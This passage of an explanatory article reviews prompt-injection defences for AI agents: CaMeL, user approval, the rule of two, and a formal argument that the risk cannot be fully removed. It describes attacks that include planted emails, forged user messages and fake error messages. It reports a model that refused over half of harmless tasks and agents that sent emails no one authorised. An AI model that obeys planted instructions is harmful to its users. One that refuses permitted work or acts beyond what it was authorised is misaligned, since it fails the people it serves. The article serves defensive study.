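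The *AgentSys* figures come from AgentDojo, a popular benchmark that probably understates the cost. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or permissions. Coding agents often have to do this, since a missing file can make the first plan useless. But if error messages can change the plan, an attacker can change it by planting a false one. Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model approve each change after seeing only a short, structured description of it, so that planted text has less chance to influence the model.

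CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several protected agents work together. One agent may treat a web page as data but include part of it in an instruction to another agent, which cannot detect that the text came from an untrusted source. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, this gap exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted source. They closed it by making agents pass data separately from instructions. With this change, no attack in their tests succeeded, but average task success on the professional benchmark fell by a further 3.2 points.

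Partial versions of these designs may provide less protection. *INFUSE* tested Progent, which restricts an agent's permissions, and a simplified check modelled on CaMeL. Neither clearly reduced attacks, and Progent cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results don't contradict the success of the full CaMeL design, which *INFUSE* did not test.

In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks when no attack was present. The researchers suspect that it recognised features of a security benchmark and became more cautious, in which case it may refuse less often in ordinary work. The refusal count is hard to reconcile with their report that the model completed 69.1% of the same tasks without CaMeL. Either some refusals did not end the task or the two figures come from different set-ups.

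### Asking a person

The last defence is to make the agent ask the user before it does anything consequential. ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the company's agents should ask for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Fortune (2025) also describes a "Watch Mode", which is meant to keep users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites, and a mode in which the agent works without the user's login details.

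User approval should work best when the harmful action looks nothing like what the user wanted. OpenAI's automated attacker once planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Most people would notice that if the agent showed them the message first, but they would be less likely to notice one wrong digit in an account number.

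There is little direct evidence of how many injections user approval stops. The closest is from Li, Dai and colleagues' experiment with manipulated agents, where participants noticed only 25.0% of attacks even when an alert interrupted their work. Frequent approval requests may make people even less careful. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, its user will see a malicious request about every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

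Xiang and colleagues argue that agents should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, as well as when it is risky. For instance, only the user knows which emails count as urgent, and improving the model cannot supply that information. People can also be wrong, as when they follow a website's instructions to install harmful software.

Users can avoid some interruptions by stating limits in advance. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 100 email threads that each combined a permitted request with one the user hadn't authorised. GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both rates fell to zero when the user said that messages to outsiders needed approval. The rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65% to 12%. These threads contained no deliberate attack, but the result suggests that users can prevent many mistakes with little effort by writing one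 clear sentence.

Another approach is to require human approval only when an agent has a dangerous combination of powers. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent may have at most two of these in a session without human approval. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the security company Pillar Security, warns that some attacks work with only two (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). For example, an assistant that reads strangers' web pages and private files but can't send anything could still give its user a false answer.

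### Which defence suits which output?

No defence covers every kind of harmful output. The table lists the defences most likely to help with each kind. These matches are based on how the defences work, because no experiment has compared all of them on the same attacks.

| Harmful output | Defences most likely to help | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| False statement or summary | Ranking instructions by source; checking other sources | A false claim that gives no instruction |
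| Offensive text | Safety training; a content filter | Hostility in polite or coded language |
| Bias | Ranking instructions by source; comparing many answers | A slant that looks reasonable in a single answer |
| Malware | A content filter; limits on what code an agent can run | Code requested in small, harmless-looking pieces |
| Exploit identification | A content filter; tiered access for verified defenders | A false account of the purpose |
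| Phishing message or site | A filter on links; attributing claims to their sender | An ordinary-looking message or login page |
| Harmful action by an agent | Limits on tools; human approval | A misuse of something the task allows |

Developers can combine defences, but the benefits don't simply add up. When Guo and colleagues used a second copy of their trained model to check its answers, the attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. Two copies of one model may make the same mistakes, however. On fixed attacks, some extra safeguards made the trained model less robust and less capable, even though most of them had helped the original model.

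### Can the problem be solved?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Fogel called it an unsolved architectural problem in June 2026 because a model has no reliable boundary between sources. That flaw is in the model itself, but CaMeL places a boundary outside the model, so systems built on the same model need not be equally exposed.

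Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument is harder to avoid because it also applies to the system around the model. They have put it in mathematical form. Suppose an agent sees exactly the same evidence in two situations, one in which a request is genuine and one in which an attacker forged it. The agent can't tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability p in both. It follows that

$$\Pr(\text{obeys the forgery}) + \Pr(\text{blocks the genuine request}) = p + (1 - p) = 1.$$

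An agent that acts half the time, for example, will make each mistake half the time.

The researchers acknowledge that the proof does not show that such pairs of situations must exist. The problem would be permanent only if agents had to keep acting on claims they can't check. A digital signature, for example, could distinguish a real approval from a forged one. But each check covers only some claims, and a company that wants an agent to work quickly and alone will be tempted to leave some unchecked.

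The researchers also used an automated attacker to exploit this weakness. It repeatedly revised its emails to get an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message that its user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. An assistant able to check the user's real messages could have caught many of these forgeries, so the experiment is stronger evidence against relying on the model's judgement than against defences in general.

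Measured success rates for prompt injection have fallen steeply, and recent system cards report rates below 1%. This matters to anyone whose attacker makes only a few attempts. But the results would show that the problem is close to solved only if the tests resembled future attacks and success stayed low when attackers adapted to the defence. Adaptive testing, in which attackers study a defence and change their methods to beat it, has defeated many published defences. The tests would also have to count false summaries and forged claims, as well as cases where the model obeys planted instructions.

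On present evidence, the pessimists are right that nobody can promise complete protection for an agent that reads strangers' text and acts on its own. But OpenAI expects to keep reducing the risk, and the results for instruction ranking and CaMeL show that large reductions are possible against the attacks tested so far.

Some suppliers now say openly that they can't remove the risk. "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection," Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, says in an interview reported in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026). This position also suits a supplier that would prefer its customers to bear the responsibility. A bank that accepts those terms has to decide which actions it could accept an attacker controlling. David C advises that a system may be a poor use for a language model if the remaining risk is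 unacceptable.
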